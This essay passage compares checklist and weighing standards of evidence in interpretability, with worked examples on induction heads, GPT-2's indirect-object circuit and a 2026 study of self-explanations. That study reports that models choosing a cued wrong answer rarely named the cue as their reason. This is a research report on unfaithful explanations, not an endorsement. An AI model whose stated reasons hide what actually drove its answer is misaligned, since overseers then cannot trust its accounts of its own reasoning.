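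The word "normally" allows for two exceptions, overdetermination and causation by absence. To illustrate the first, suppose an unstable atom always decays to a ground state G through one of two intermediate states, S₁ or S₂. If it passes through S₁, then S₁ causes it to reach G, but P(G | S₁) = P(G | S₂) = P(G), so S₁ and G are uncorrelated. Redundant heads create the same situation in language models, so this exception may matter more in interpretability than in medicine. In causation by absence, no process connects the cause to the effect, as when a trade at the stock exchange fails to happen because nobody charged a phone. This is less of a problem in a network, because an inactive feature still has a value, zero, which later layers read.

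Shan and Williamson also set a high standard for establishing a claim. The evidence has to justify high confidence that the claim is true and that new evidence won't overturn it. They accept that a claim can meet this standard and still be false. Wilde (2025), in *Evidential Pluralism and accounts of establishing*, replies that some philosophers count only true claims as established, and thinks the theory would be better if it stayed neutral between the two views. Suppose everyone in 2024 had justifiably regarded it as established that refusal depends on a single direction, and this later turned out to be false. Shan and Williamson would still say the claim had been established in 2024, but philosophers who require truth would not.

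Evidential Pluralism conflicts with the evidence hierarchies used in evidence-based medicine, which put randomised trials or reviews of them at the top and research on mechanisms near the bottom. One hierarchy, from the State University of New York, places laboratory and animal research below "ideas, editorials, opinions". Shan and Williamson reject any single ranking that mixes association studies with research on mechanisms, though they agree that good trials are especially informative association studies. A large, well-run trial can be enough to establish causation, because it leaves a mechanism as the only reasonable explanation of the result. A trial is also sometimes unnecessary. The mechanism of a parachute, together with casual observation, is enough evidence that parachutes work.

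The theory requires only that a suitable mechanism exists. In medicine, researchers may not know whether any mechanism links a chemical to a disease, but in a network an intervention can affect the output only through the computations that follow it, so some mechanism must exist. It is harder to show that this mechanism accounts for the correlation in ordinary runs. The learned direction in GPT-2 Small's MLP seems to fail that test. If Makelov and colleagues are right, patching it worked through a dormant pathway, and that pathway can't explain how the model normally gets the name right.

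### Why a different method counts for more than a repeat

Hill gave more weight to similar results from different kinds of study than to exact repetition. He borrowed a colleague's example, in which researchers ask patients in hospital for ulcer surgery or a simple hernia operation about recent domestic crises, and compare the two groups. A man whose wife has just left him still needs his perforated ulcer treated at once, but he may put off a hernia operation. Crises will therefore seem more common among ulcer patients even if crises don't cause ulcers, and repeating the study would give the same wrong answer. The evidence on smoking was better because 29 studies that looked back at patients' histories and 7 that followed people forward in time had broadly agreed.

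An invented calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a method always gives a favourable result when a claim is true. When the claim is false, there is a 20 per cent chance that a flaw in the method, such as an unnatural replacement activation, makes every run favourable. If there is no such flaw, each run still has a 12.5 per cent chance of being favourable by luck. A single run is then favourable to a false claim with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. By Bayes' rule,

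odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | true) / P(evidence | false).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If the claim starts with a probability of 20 per cent (odds of 1 to 4), favourable results change that probability as follows.

| Favourable results | P(evidence \| false) | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.30 | 3.3 | 45% |
| Two runs of the same method | 0.21 | 4.7 | 54% |
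| Any number of runs of the same method | More than 0.20 | Less than 5 | Below 56% |
| One run each of two methods with independent flaws | 0.09 | 11.1 | 74% |

Agreement between two different methods is better evidence than many runs of one, because repetition reduces random error but doesn't correct a flaw in the method. This advantage disappears if both methods share the flaw. For example, zeroing an attention head's output and zeroing a direction within that output are different experiments, but both may push the model into a state it never enters without intervention.

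In *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?*, Jones, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) argue that association studies and mechanistic studies are particularly valuable together because each can reveal the other's typical mistakes. An association study shows whether a mechanism has any net effect when other mechanisms counteract it. A mechanistic study helps show whether an association comes from the proposed cause or from something else.

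Researchers can measure how much two methods agree. *Verdicts*, from the same unsigned 2026 project as *Interpretive Validity*, recommends the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of components that both methods find by the number that at least one finds. If one method finds 20 heads, another finds 26, and 15 heads are on both lists, the similarity is 15/31, or about 0.48. *Verdicts* calls the components that every method finds the robust core, and considers claims about them better supported than claims about the full list.

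Keeping only the core can discard real causes, though. Chen and colleagues' analysis implies that a researcher who kept only the connections found by both noising and denoising would lose the redundant ones and those that work only as a group. Methods may disagree because one is wrong or because they detect different kinds of cause.

### Induction heads

The best-known case of agreement between methods concerns the two-head circuit for repeated sequences. The second head, called an induction head, matches a token to its earlier occurrence and predicts the token that followed it. *Verdicts* lists five kinds of evidence for this account, each of which could mislead by itself. It credits Olsson and colleagues (2022) with showing that the heads are necessary, sufficient and specific.

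| Evidence | What it supports | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns | The head attends to the token after the earlier occurrence | Later layers may not use what the head brings over |
| Weights | The later head can read what the earlier head writes | The model may hardly use that connection |
| Training history | The heads form during an abrupt change in training | Something else may have changed at the same time |
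| Searches in other models | Similar heads recur | The search may rely on attention patterns and share their weakness |
| Ablation | Predictions get worse without the heads | The ablation may have caused general damage |

It is hard to think of one error that would produce all five results. An ablation that merely damaged the model wouldn't explain why the weights of the two heads fit together, and a coincidence in training wouldn't explain the attention patterns. The weights and attention patterns are evidence of mechanism, while the ablation is evidence of difference-making. *Verdicts* slightly overstates the case when it says each method has a different way of failing, since searching for heads with the right attention pattern is closer to repeating the first test.

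The original evidence was also uneven. Olsson and colleagues made the wider claim that induction heads may be the main source of in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use patterns in its prompt. They described their evidence for this claim as causal in small models without MLPs, but only correlational in larger models with MLPs. The case for the wider claim is therefore much weaker in the models that people use.

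Later tests support the outline of the mechanism better than the details. In Redwood Research's causal scrubbing experiment, the textbook account did much worse than a version with extra pathways and a head that matches three tokens. The circuit that Shi and colleagues tested also failed their test of equivalence with the full model. These results make it doubtful that the simple pair of heads is sufficient. Agreement among the five kinds of evidence couldn't have shown whether the head matched one token or three, because most of them would have looked much the same either way.

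### A scheme with five tiers

*Verdicts* turns this sort of judgement into five tiers. It cites Hill's viewpoints and GRADE as sources, and notes that Hill didn't intend a checklist. The scheme is only an unsigned proposal, and *Verdicts* reports no test of whether different judges would place the same claim in the same tier.

| Tier | Main evidence required | Example in *Verdicts* |
|---|---|---|
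| Proposed | A defined claim, a measurement and a prediction that could fail | Probes and feature descriptions without an intervention |
| Causally suggestive | Ablation does more than a random control of the same size | The circuit for indirect object identification, as first evaluated |
| Mechanistically supported | The mechanism is sufficient and specific, and the result replicates | Induction heads |
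| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the mechanism recurs on new prompts or in another model size | Induction heads, as the strongest candidate |
| Validated (within scope) | Researchers know what every component does, and have confirmed a new quantitative prediction and tested the limits of the claim | Modular addition in a small transformer |

Two other verdicts are separate from the tiers. A claim is disconfirmed if one of its predictions fails or if the result is an artefact of the method. It is underdetermined if the evidence fits two or more accounts about equally well.

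In practice the scheme works largely as a checklist. A claim moves up only when it meets all the conditions for the next tier, and partial success leaves it where it was. The weakest of five types of validity sets the limit. In symbols, if evidence of type i permits at most tier cᵢ, the claim's tier can't be higher than

min(c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄, c₅).

A claim with unreliable measurements therefore stays at "proposed", however good the rest of the evidence. That may be reasonable, because every other result depends on the measurements. It is less reasonable to require replication before a claim can count as mechanistically supported, as the scheme does. Hill's approach allows strong evidence of one kind to compensate for missing evidence of another, which taking the minimum rules out. At the nickel refinery, one enormous and specific effect made up for the lack of a second study, and a minimum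 rule would have held back the verdict.

The examples also suggest that the conditions leave more to judgement than they seem to. *Verdicts* places GPT-2 Small's circuit for choosing a later year in the third tier, and mentions its structural plausibility and specificity. That tier also requires the circuit to be sufficient, but this one failed all the strict tests by Shi and colleagues. It beat random circuits, so it might count as sufficient if the tolerance is generous. *Verdicts* lets researchers choose the tolerance as long as they state it.

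Other parts of the scheme are closer to weighing. New evidence can move a claim to a lower tier. *Verdicts* gives the example of Miller and colleagues, who found in 2024 that the circuit for indirect object identification scored below 0.50 for sufficiency when they resampled the other components' activations instead of using averages. A full verdict also lists the strongest and weakest evidence, the main gap and the scope of the claim. Someone who rejects the tiers could still use that format, because a reader can see from it which experiment to run next.

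### Objections to weighing

Plausible mechanisms are easy to invent. The philosopher Miriam Solomon, whom Jones and colleagues quote, warns that accounts of mechanisms tend to be incomplete but read like complete stories. Doctors once had plausible reasons for bloodletting and for putting babies to sleep on their stomachs. Mechanisms are even easier to invent in interpretability, because a language model will write a fitting description even for features of a random network.

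In *Applying Evidential Pluralism to the social sciences*, Shan and Williamson (2021) answer that a story about a mechanism doesn't establish that the mechanism exists. Researchers have to either confirm its key features or rule out other explanations of the correlation, and they also have to check that no opposing mechanism cancels it. This handles the case of bloodletting, where an association study would have exposed the error. It is less help in choosing between rival accounts that share the checked features, such as the two XOR formulas that both fitted one small network perfectly.

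The opposite complaint is that people have identified causes without knowing the mechanism. In 1854 John Snow compared London houses supplied by two water companies. Cholera killed 71 people per 10,000 houses where the water was polluted with sewage, and 5 per 10,000 where it was not. Robert Koch's work on the bacterium came about thirty years later. According to Hill, the delay made Snow's case harder to defend against critics but did not really weaken it.

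Defenders of Evidential Pluralism can accept this, because they require only evidence that a mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details. A 14-fold difference tied to one company's water is hard to explain unless something in the water was killing people. But if a strong enough association also counts as evidence of a mechanism, requiring evidence of a mechanism adds little in the clearest cases. The requirement matters most when the association is weak or has several possible explanations, as is often true in interpretability, where ablation effects are often modest and may come from general damage to the model.

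Motivated reasoning is a more serious problem, because people who want a claim to be true can give too much weight to whatever supports it. Jones and colleagues cite Andreoletti and Teira (2019), who argue that rules such as "approve the drug after two positive trials" leave less to discretion than standards do, and are therefore harder to game. Jones and colleagues also mention aducanumab, a drug that American regulators approved early, largely on evidence about its mechanism, and that its manufacturer later abandoned.

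Jones and colleagues, who include Williamson, have several replies. Requiring a review to include all relevant studies leaves less room for picking the favourable ones. Reviewers can check studies against others with different biases, and can rate each mechanistic study for its risk of bias, as they already do for trials. Evidential Pluralism also raises the standard of proof by requiring evidence good enough that further research is unlikely to change the verdict. Institutions can also structure how the judgement is made. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, which decides whether substances cause cancer, divides the evidence among subgroups, combines their conclusions by a fixed procedure and has strict rules on conflicts of interest.

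These replies are persuasive for an agency that reviews other people's work, but interpretability has no such agency. In most papers, the team that proposes a mechanism also chooses the tests and decides how much each result counts. Readers can't weigh an experiment that the team ran but didn't report. The most convincing safeguards on the list are also fixed procedures, like those in a checklist, so anyone who uses them to defend weighing indicators partly concedes the objection.

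Even honest judges may disagree. *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* argues that teachers present Hill's list as a checklist without any method for reaching a final assessment. Hill gave no weights for the items on it. Bayes' rule partly helps, because it separates what people believed beforehand from what the evidence adds. Suppose two judges agree that a pair of results has a likelihood ratio of 11.1, but one initially gives the claim a 20 per cent probability and the other 5 per cent. The results raise these probabilities to 74 and 37 per cent. A second, independent pair of equally strong results raises them to 97 and 87 per cent, so the disagreement shrinks with enough evidence.

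Judges may also disagree about the likelihood ratio, which depends on how often a method gives misleading results. Höfler recommends assigning explicit probabilities to the possible biases and calculating how they affect the conclusion. In interpretability, researchers can estimate some of these probabilities with null controls. If a search for a direction "succeeds" in 30 of 100 networks with random weights, 30 per cent is a reasonable first estimate of how often it would succeed when there is nothing to find.

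No choice of weights can decide between two accounts that predict the same results. *Verdicts* gives the example of a circuit that fills in variable names in Python documentation. The circuit might track which name belongs to which argument, or it might copy whatever stands at a fixed distance. If the patching results are equally likely on both accounts, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the results don't change any judge's relative confidence in the two. Telling them apart would require testing the model on prompts where the right name isn't at the usual distance.

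## Both ways of judging applied to the same findings

An invented example shows when a checklist and a weighing of indicators lead to different verdicts. Suppose a claim has a 20 per cent chance of being true (odds of 1/4), and researchers run five independent tests on it. True claims pass each test 90 per cent of the time and false claims 30 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, each pass multiplies the odds by 3 (0.9/0.3) and each failure divides them by 7 (0.7/0.1). Five passes give odds of 1/4 × 3⁵, or about 61 to 1, while four passes and one failure give 1/4 × 3⁴/7, or about 2.9 to 1.

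| Tests passed | All-or-nothing checklist | Probability if the tests are independent | Probability if 10% of false claims pass everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | Accept | 98% | 59% |
| Four | Reject | 74% | 76% |
| Three | Reject | 12% | 13% |

If the tests are independent, the rules differ mainly over claims that fail only one test. Out of 1,000 claims like this one, a strict checklist would accept 118 of the 200 true ones and 2 of the 800 false ones. Also accepting claims that fail one test would add 66 true claims and 23 false ones. Whether that is better depends on how harmful it is to accept a false claim compared with rejecting a true one.

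The last column assumes that the tests share a flaw, such as an unnatural replacement activation, which lets one false claim in ten pass all of them. Five passes then justify only 59 per cent confidence, whichever rule a judge uses. A claim that fails one of the five tests is more credible than a claim that passes them all, because a false claim helped by the flaw would have passed every test.

Nobody knows the corresponding rates for real interpretability tests, so we can't use the example to calculate a percentage for a published finding. But real findings raise the same two problems: mixed test results and a flaw shared by several tests.

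### The circuit for indirect object identification

The circuit in GPT-2 Small that completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" has been tested more than any other. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated prompts of this kind from 15 templates. Across 100,000 prompts, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

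Working back from the output, they found heads for each of three steps: finding the names, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the remaining name. Some heads detect the second "John" and record where the first one was. Four others, the S-inhibition heads, carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes three name mover heads attend less to "John". The name movers then copy the name they attend to, normally "Mary". Two negative name movers make the right answer less likely, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident.

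Some of the evidence for this account doesn't depend on ablation. When Wang and colleagues passed the model's representation of a name directly through a name mover's weights, that name was among the top five outputs more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. They also tested whether the early heads pass on who the repeated person is or where the name first appeared. Patching in a false position lowered the logit difference at least 88 per cent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Patching in a different name at the same position had less than 8 per cent of that effect. The patching comparison is evidence of mechanism, because removing the early heads would have done damage whichever they passed on.

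The scores for the whole circuit were mixed. Wang and colleagues ran the circuit alone by replacing the output of every other head with its average on similar sentences about three different people. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's performance. Each head in the circuit contributed at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference once certain other heads were removed. The gap in the completeness test was small when they chose the heads to remove at random or by type, but when they searched for the worst case it reached 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire preference for the right name.

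Wang and colleagues looked so hard for missing parts because of the backup heads. Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. They added the eight strongest of these to the circuit, although only four closely resembled name movers before the ablation. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads matched the model's performance more closely than the full circuit did, with a gap of 0.1 rather than 0.46. But it was much easier to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete, so judging by faithfulness alone would have favoured the worse account.

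The account also led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on repetition to rule out "John", repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence was about John. They concede that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what happens inside the model on these prompts.

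### What the later tests found

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the faithfulness test with small changes to the method.

| Change | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablating connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Using activations from another prompt instead of averages | Lower |
| Ablating at every token position, including those where the circuit's heads should work | Lower |
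| Computing the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Using sentences in which the repeated name comes first | Higher |
| Working out a percentage for each prompt before averaging | Much higher |

The last change, to the order of averaging and taking percentages, can greatly affect the score. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both, so the score is 100 per cent. Taking percentages first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5. On real prompts, Miller and colleagues found a few scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit matched the model fairly well on average but not on many individual prompts.

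Wang and colleagues described a circuit of particular connections at particular token positions, but they tested it by ablating heads. Miller and colleagues ablated the connections at those positions, which fits the original hypothesis best, and the median score was well over 100 per cent. A score above 100 per cent means the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the model does.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Replacing activations with averages keeps the information that a name should come next, so the test covers only how the model picks the name. Zeroing the activations removes that information too, so the circuit would also need the parts that make the model output a name. They show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which don't change between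 prompts. Zeroing the connection breaks the program, but replacing its value with one from another prompt has no effect. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether tracking positions counts as part of the task.

This explains why zeros and averages can give different results without either being wrong. The order of averaging and the number of reference prompts also affect the result, but neither corresponds to a different question about the model. Those differences are therefore a reason to trust the original 87 per cent less, whatever claim it is used to support.

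A more recent test concerns the model's mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, collected 884 prompts, out of 100,000, on which GPT-2 Small chose the wrong name. With averages in place of the other heads, the circuit scored 0.956 for faithfulness and agreed with about 99.5 per cent of the model's right answers, but it reproduced only 15.2 per cent of the wrong ones. Errors are so rare here that they hardly affect an average. With activations from other prompts, faithfulness fell to 0.644 and the circuit reproduced 40.6 per cent of the errors. But it also agreed with only 91.2 per cent of the right answers, so some of the improvement may come from a circuit that simply makes more mistakes. (These faithfulness scores subtract what an empty circuit achieves, so they aren't directly comparable with the original 87 per cent.)

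Zhang and colleagues then restored 63 of the missing head outputs, each at a specified token position. On 26,000 new prompts, on which the model made 225 errors, the share of errors reproduced rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent, while agreement on right answers fell by 0.4 percentage points. Random additions with the same structure reproduced at most 41.3 per cent of the errors.

Some of the restored heads carry information about the object in the sentence. When Zhang and colleagues replaced that information with what the same heads carry for "snack", the circuit chose the right name again on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. When they also held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. So GPT-2 Small's choice between Mary and John sometimes depends on what John is giving, which the three-step algorithm doesn't include.

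### Two verdicts on the circuit

The verdict depends on which claim someone makes about the circuit.

| Claim about GPT-2 Small | All-or-nothing checklist | Weighing the indicators |
|---|---|---|
| These 26 heads matter more for the task than other heads do | Accept, if the list asks for an ablation with random controls | Very credible |
| Name movers copy the remaining name, guided by a signal about where the repeated name first appeared | Reject, if the list includes the strict tests of the whole circuit | Credible on prompts like those tested |
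| These 26 heads account for everything the model does on the task | Reject | Not credible |

The two ways of judging lead to different conclusions about the copying account. As a whole, the circuit fails all three strict tests by Shi and colleagues, who also found that its faithfulness rises and falls irregularly as they remove more connections. It would also fail a requirement to reproduce the model's errors. Someone who weighs the evidence would count these failures mainly against the claim that the list of heads is complete. The copying account has support from the weights, the position experiment and a successful prediction. An artefact of averaging could have inflated the faithfulness score, but it wouldn't make the name movers' weights copy names.

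The experiments on errors even give the copying account some support. When Zhang and colleagues patched the altered signal from the S-inhibition heads into the original circuit's name movers, the circuit chose the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts. The pathway that Wang and colleagues described is therefore involved in many of the mistakes too, although their account lacked some of its inputs.

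A defender of checklists could reply that the strict tests were never about copying, and that this narrower claim might well pass a checklist written for it. I think that is right, and such a checklist would remove much of the disagreement. But someone would have to decide which requirements suit the claim.

The tiered scheme from the *Verdicts* project falls between the two. *Verdict Tier 2*, the page on "causally suggestive" claims, puts the circuit in that tier because its sufficiency and specificity remain in doubt. A claim would drop to a lower tier if its effect vanished under a more suitable ablation or was no larger than the effect of random components, but neither has happened to this circuit.

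Researchers still use the published circuit to test search algorithms. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, compares the heads found by six algorithms with the published ones. Miller and colleagues warn that such comparisons can mislead if the algorithm and the original study used different ablations. In their tests on compiled transformers, three algorithms seemed to miss part of the correct circuit, but recovered it perfectly once the researchers defined the correct circuit using the same kind of ablation as the algorithms.

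### Whether an explanation reuses the cause of an answer

When a chatbot is asked why it gave an answer, it produces the explanation in a separate computation after the answer is written, and could make up a plausible reason from the answer alone. The explanation may therefore be unrelated to how the model reached the answer, though people usually assume the two are connected. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tested whether the later computation uses what originally caused the answer.

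Eftekharizadeh introduced a known cause by adding to multiple-choice questions a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Across 2,116 questions, this cue raised the rate at which the models chose that option by 68.3 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 65.0 for Qwen3-8B and 63.8 for Llama-3.2-3B. The models' explanations gave the cue as the reason in 6.4 per cent of cases for Qwen3-8B and in less than 2 per cent for the other two. These low rates don't settle whether the models used the cue while writing their explanations, because a model might use it without mentioning it.

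The internal tests therefore compared two versions of each prompt. In both, the model had to explain the same wrong answer, but the expert recommended that answer in one version and a different wrong option in the other. Eftekharizadeh measured how far an intervention shifted the probabilities of the explanation's first token towards those of the other version, where 1 is the shift produced by changing the cue itself. Changing the cue changes both which option the expert named and whether the expert agrees with the answer. The design can't separate these, so even a clear effect would not show that the model keeps track of which option the expert named.

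Three common kinds of evidence looked favourable at first.

| Evidence | Favourable result | Control | Result of the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The top components had 2.42 times the effect of random ones | Repeat on separate questions, with a minimum ratio of 2.0 set in advance | 1.85 |
| Transport | Patching activations from the answer into the explanation moved the output by 0.194 | Patch from a run with the other cue | 0.189 |
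| Recoverability | A direction predicted the cue almost perfectly, and erasing it affected the explanation in one model | Erase a direction fitted to scrambled labels | 61 to 76 per cent of the same effect |

The transport result is the easiest to interpret. If the activations carried the cue into the explanation, changing which cue they came from should change the result, but it made almost no difference. In a version that kept the prompts the same length, the difference was −0.0017, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.041 to 0.022. Inserting activations from another computation seems to disturb the explanation whatever they contain.

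The recoverability test produced the strongest case. For each pair of cues, Eftekharizadeh fitted a direction that separates them and tested it on new questions. R² was between 0.94 and 0.97 in the three models, where 1 means that the directions account for all of the variation. Erasing the direction in Llama-3.2-3B shifted the explanation by 0.0028, which is only 0.28 per cent of the effect of changing the cue, but the interval excluded zero. The shift was also clearly larger than the one from erasing a random direction drawn to match the spread of the model's activations, with all three random seeds.

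Eftekharizadeh also scrambled the option labels separately for each training question and fitted a new direction by the same procedure. This direction contained no consistent information about the cue, yet erasing it reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect, probably because it was still built from differences between pairs of prompts and so could pick up whatever tends to change with a prompt's wording. The two erasures changed the activations by similar amounts, so the size of the change doesn't explain the result. However, scrambling also altered which options the procedure compared, so the control isn't perfectly matched.

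The other two models gave even less support. Qwen3-1.7B showed no detectable effect, and the one detectable effect in Qwen3-8B was about 0.01% of the effect of changing the cue. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the experiments do not establish that the explanations use the cue. They don't rule this out either, because the models could use the cue through an untested route.

### Two verdicts on the self-explanation study

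Eftekharizadeh set a rule for the recoverability test before looking at the final data. The effect had to be distinguishable from zero, and the control had to reproduce less than half of it, even at the upper end of the confidence interval. The control's effect also had to lie between −0.1 and 0.1. None of the three models met the rule.

For these three models, a careful weighing of the evidence agrees with the fixed rule. The controls show that favourable results are almost as common when the cue's identity plays no part, so their likelihood ratios should be close to 1 and the probability should stay near 20 per cent. Someone weighing the evidence before seeing the controls could easily have reached the opposite verdict. If each favourable result multiplied the odds by 3, as a pass did in the invented example, three of them would raise the probability from 20 per cent to 87 per cent.

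The verdicts differ for a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B. Here Eftekharizadeh replaced the activation's value along the cue direction with its value under the other cue. The explanation shifted by 0.00047, about 0.05 per cent of the effect of changing the cue, and the result met the rule in all six comparisons. But the replacement changed the activations about three times as much along the real direction as along the scrambled direction and about twelve times as much as along the random direction.

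That difference alone could produce a pass. Suppose the scrambled direction would have the same effect as the real one if the changes were equally large. A change a third as large would then produce roughly a third of the effect, which is below the limit of a half. The rule set no limit on such differences, so Eftekharizadeh reports the result as a pass but adds that it can't support a clean causal interpretation.

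Someone weighing this result would give it little credit, because erasing the same direction had no detectable effect where the changes were of similar size. The cue was also about as easy to decode in this model as in Llama-3.2-3B (an R² of 0.94 compared with 0.95), but it shifted this model's answers by 29.7 points, less than half as much as in Llama-3.2-3B. How well a direction predicts the cue is evidently a poor guide to how much the cue affects the model's answers.

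The fixed rule is more lenient here than a weighing of the evidence because it didn't cover the main weakness, whereas the fixed tests were stricter for the name-finding circuit. Fixing the procedure in advance did help with another result from the same model. On the data used to settle the design, erasing the cue direction had a small effect of 0.0018, and the interval excluded zero. On the final data, the estimate was −0.0006 and the interval included zero. The rules didn't allow reporting the earlier figure instead.

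### Which checklists would have required the scrambled labels

None of the interpretability checklists described earlier specifies this control. Each has a related item, but the random direction, which missed the problem, would have satisfied most of those items.

Lin and Liu would have the author state the assumption that the effect depends on the cue, then test it or say what would count against it. A comparison with the random direction would test it. Joshi and colleagues' item on alternatives not yet ruled out might have prompted this control, but only if the author already suspected the fitting procedure. Lan and colleagues ask for a comparison with null baselines but don't say which baselines to use. Shi and colleagues' tests compare circuits with random circuits and have no version for directions. *Verdict Tier 2* specifies random components, equal in number to the real ones.

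Earlier work used the same idea. Control tasks for probes also replace meaningful labels with arbitrary ones, and Makelov and colleagues repeated their whole search on an MLP with random weights. Eftekharizadeh adds a general requirement to build the control by the same procedure as the real test, remove only the identity of the variable, and report anything that still differs, including the size of the change. A checklist could include that wording, but authors would still have to work out what it means for their own method, because scrambling labels makes sense for a fitted direction but not for a patched attention head.

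People who weigh indicators might not ask for this control either, but they have a reason to, because the scrambled direction helps them estimate the likelihood ratio.

### A claim about Claude Sonnet 4.5

Both studies used small models. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, make a much broader claim about Anthropic's models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. They report that a language model keeps a small set of representations that it can put into words and reason with, while most of its processing happens outside that set. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of how information becomes available to conscious thought in the brain. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences.

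They find these representations with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, it averages the effect of a small change in the residual stream on the final layer:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ),

taken over a thousand prompts and over the current and later token positions. Combining this with the model's output weights gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Strengthening that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the token now or later.

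Because the method selects directions for their effect on future words, that effect is weak evidence that the representations are special. The same problem arises when researchers confirm a refusal direction with the prompts that produced it. Properties that played no part in the selection are stronger evidence. For example, Gurnee and colleagues report that a model with these representations suppressed still writes fluently but does poorly at complex reasoning. If suppression damaged the whole model, fluency should suffer too, although complex reasoning may just be easier to disrupt. Suppressing an equal amount of other activity would distinguish these explanations.

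The most persuasive evidence from Gurnee and colleagues is probably a prediction about training. If models reason with representations of things they might say, then teaching a model what to say when someone interrupts it and asks it to reflect should also change what it does when nobody interrupts. They trained a model to state ethical principles in such reflections, and its behaviour improved when nobody interrupted it. Removing the new representations largely reversed the improvement. The prediction could have come true by luck even if their account were false, but the result is harder to explain away than another correlation.

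Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the work, including Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they mention that Anthropic's paper was still changing in May and June, partly in response to their questions. Questions at that stage can lead to new experiments, but someone judging a finished paper has to rely on the experiments already in it.

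Gurnee and colleagues define a set of representations as workspace-like if it has five properties: the model can report them, control them, reason with them and use them flexibly, and they make up only a small part of its processing. The claim is that all five hold, so strong evidence for four can't make up for the absence of the fifth. A checklist is the right form for this definition, but someone still has to weigh the evidence for each property. Even if each property independently has a 90 per cent chance of being real, the probability that all five are is only 59 per cent.
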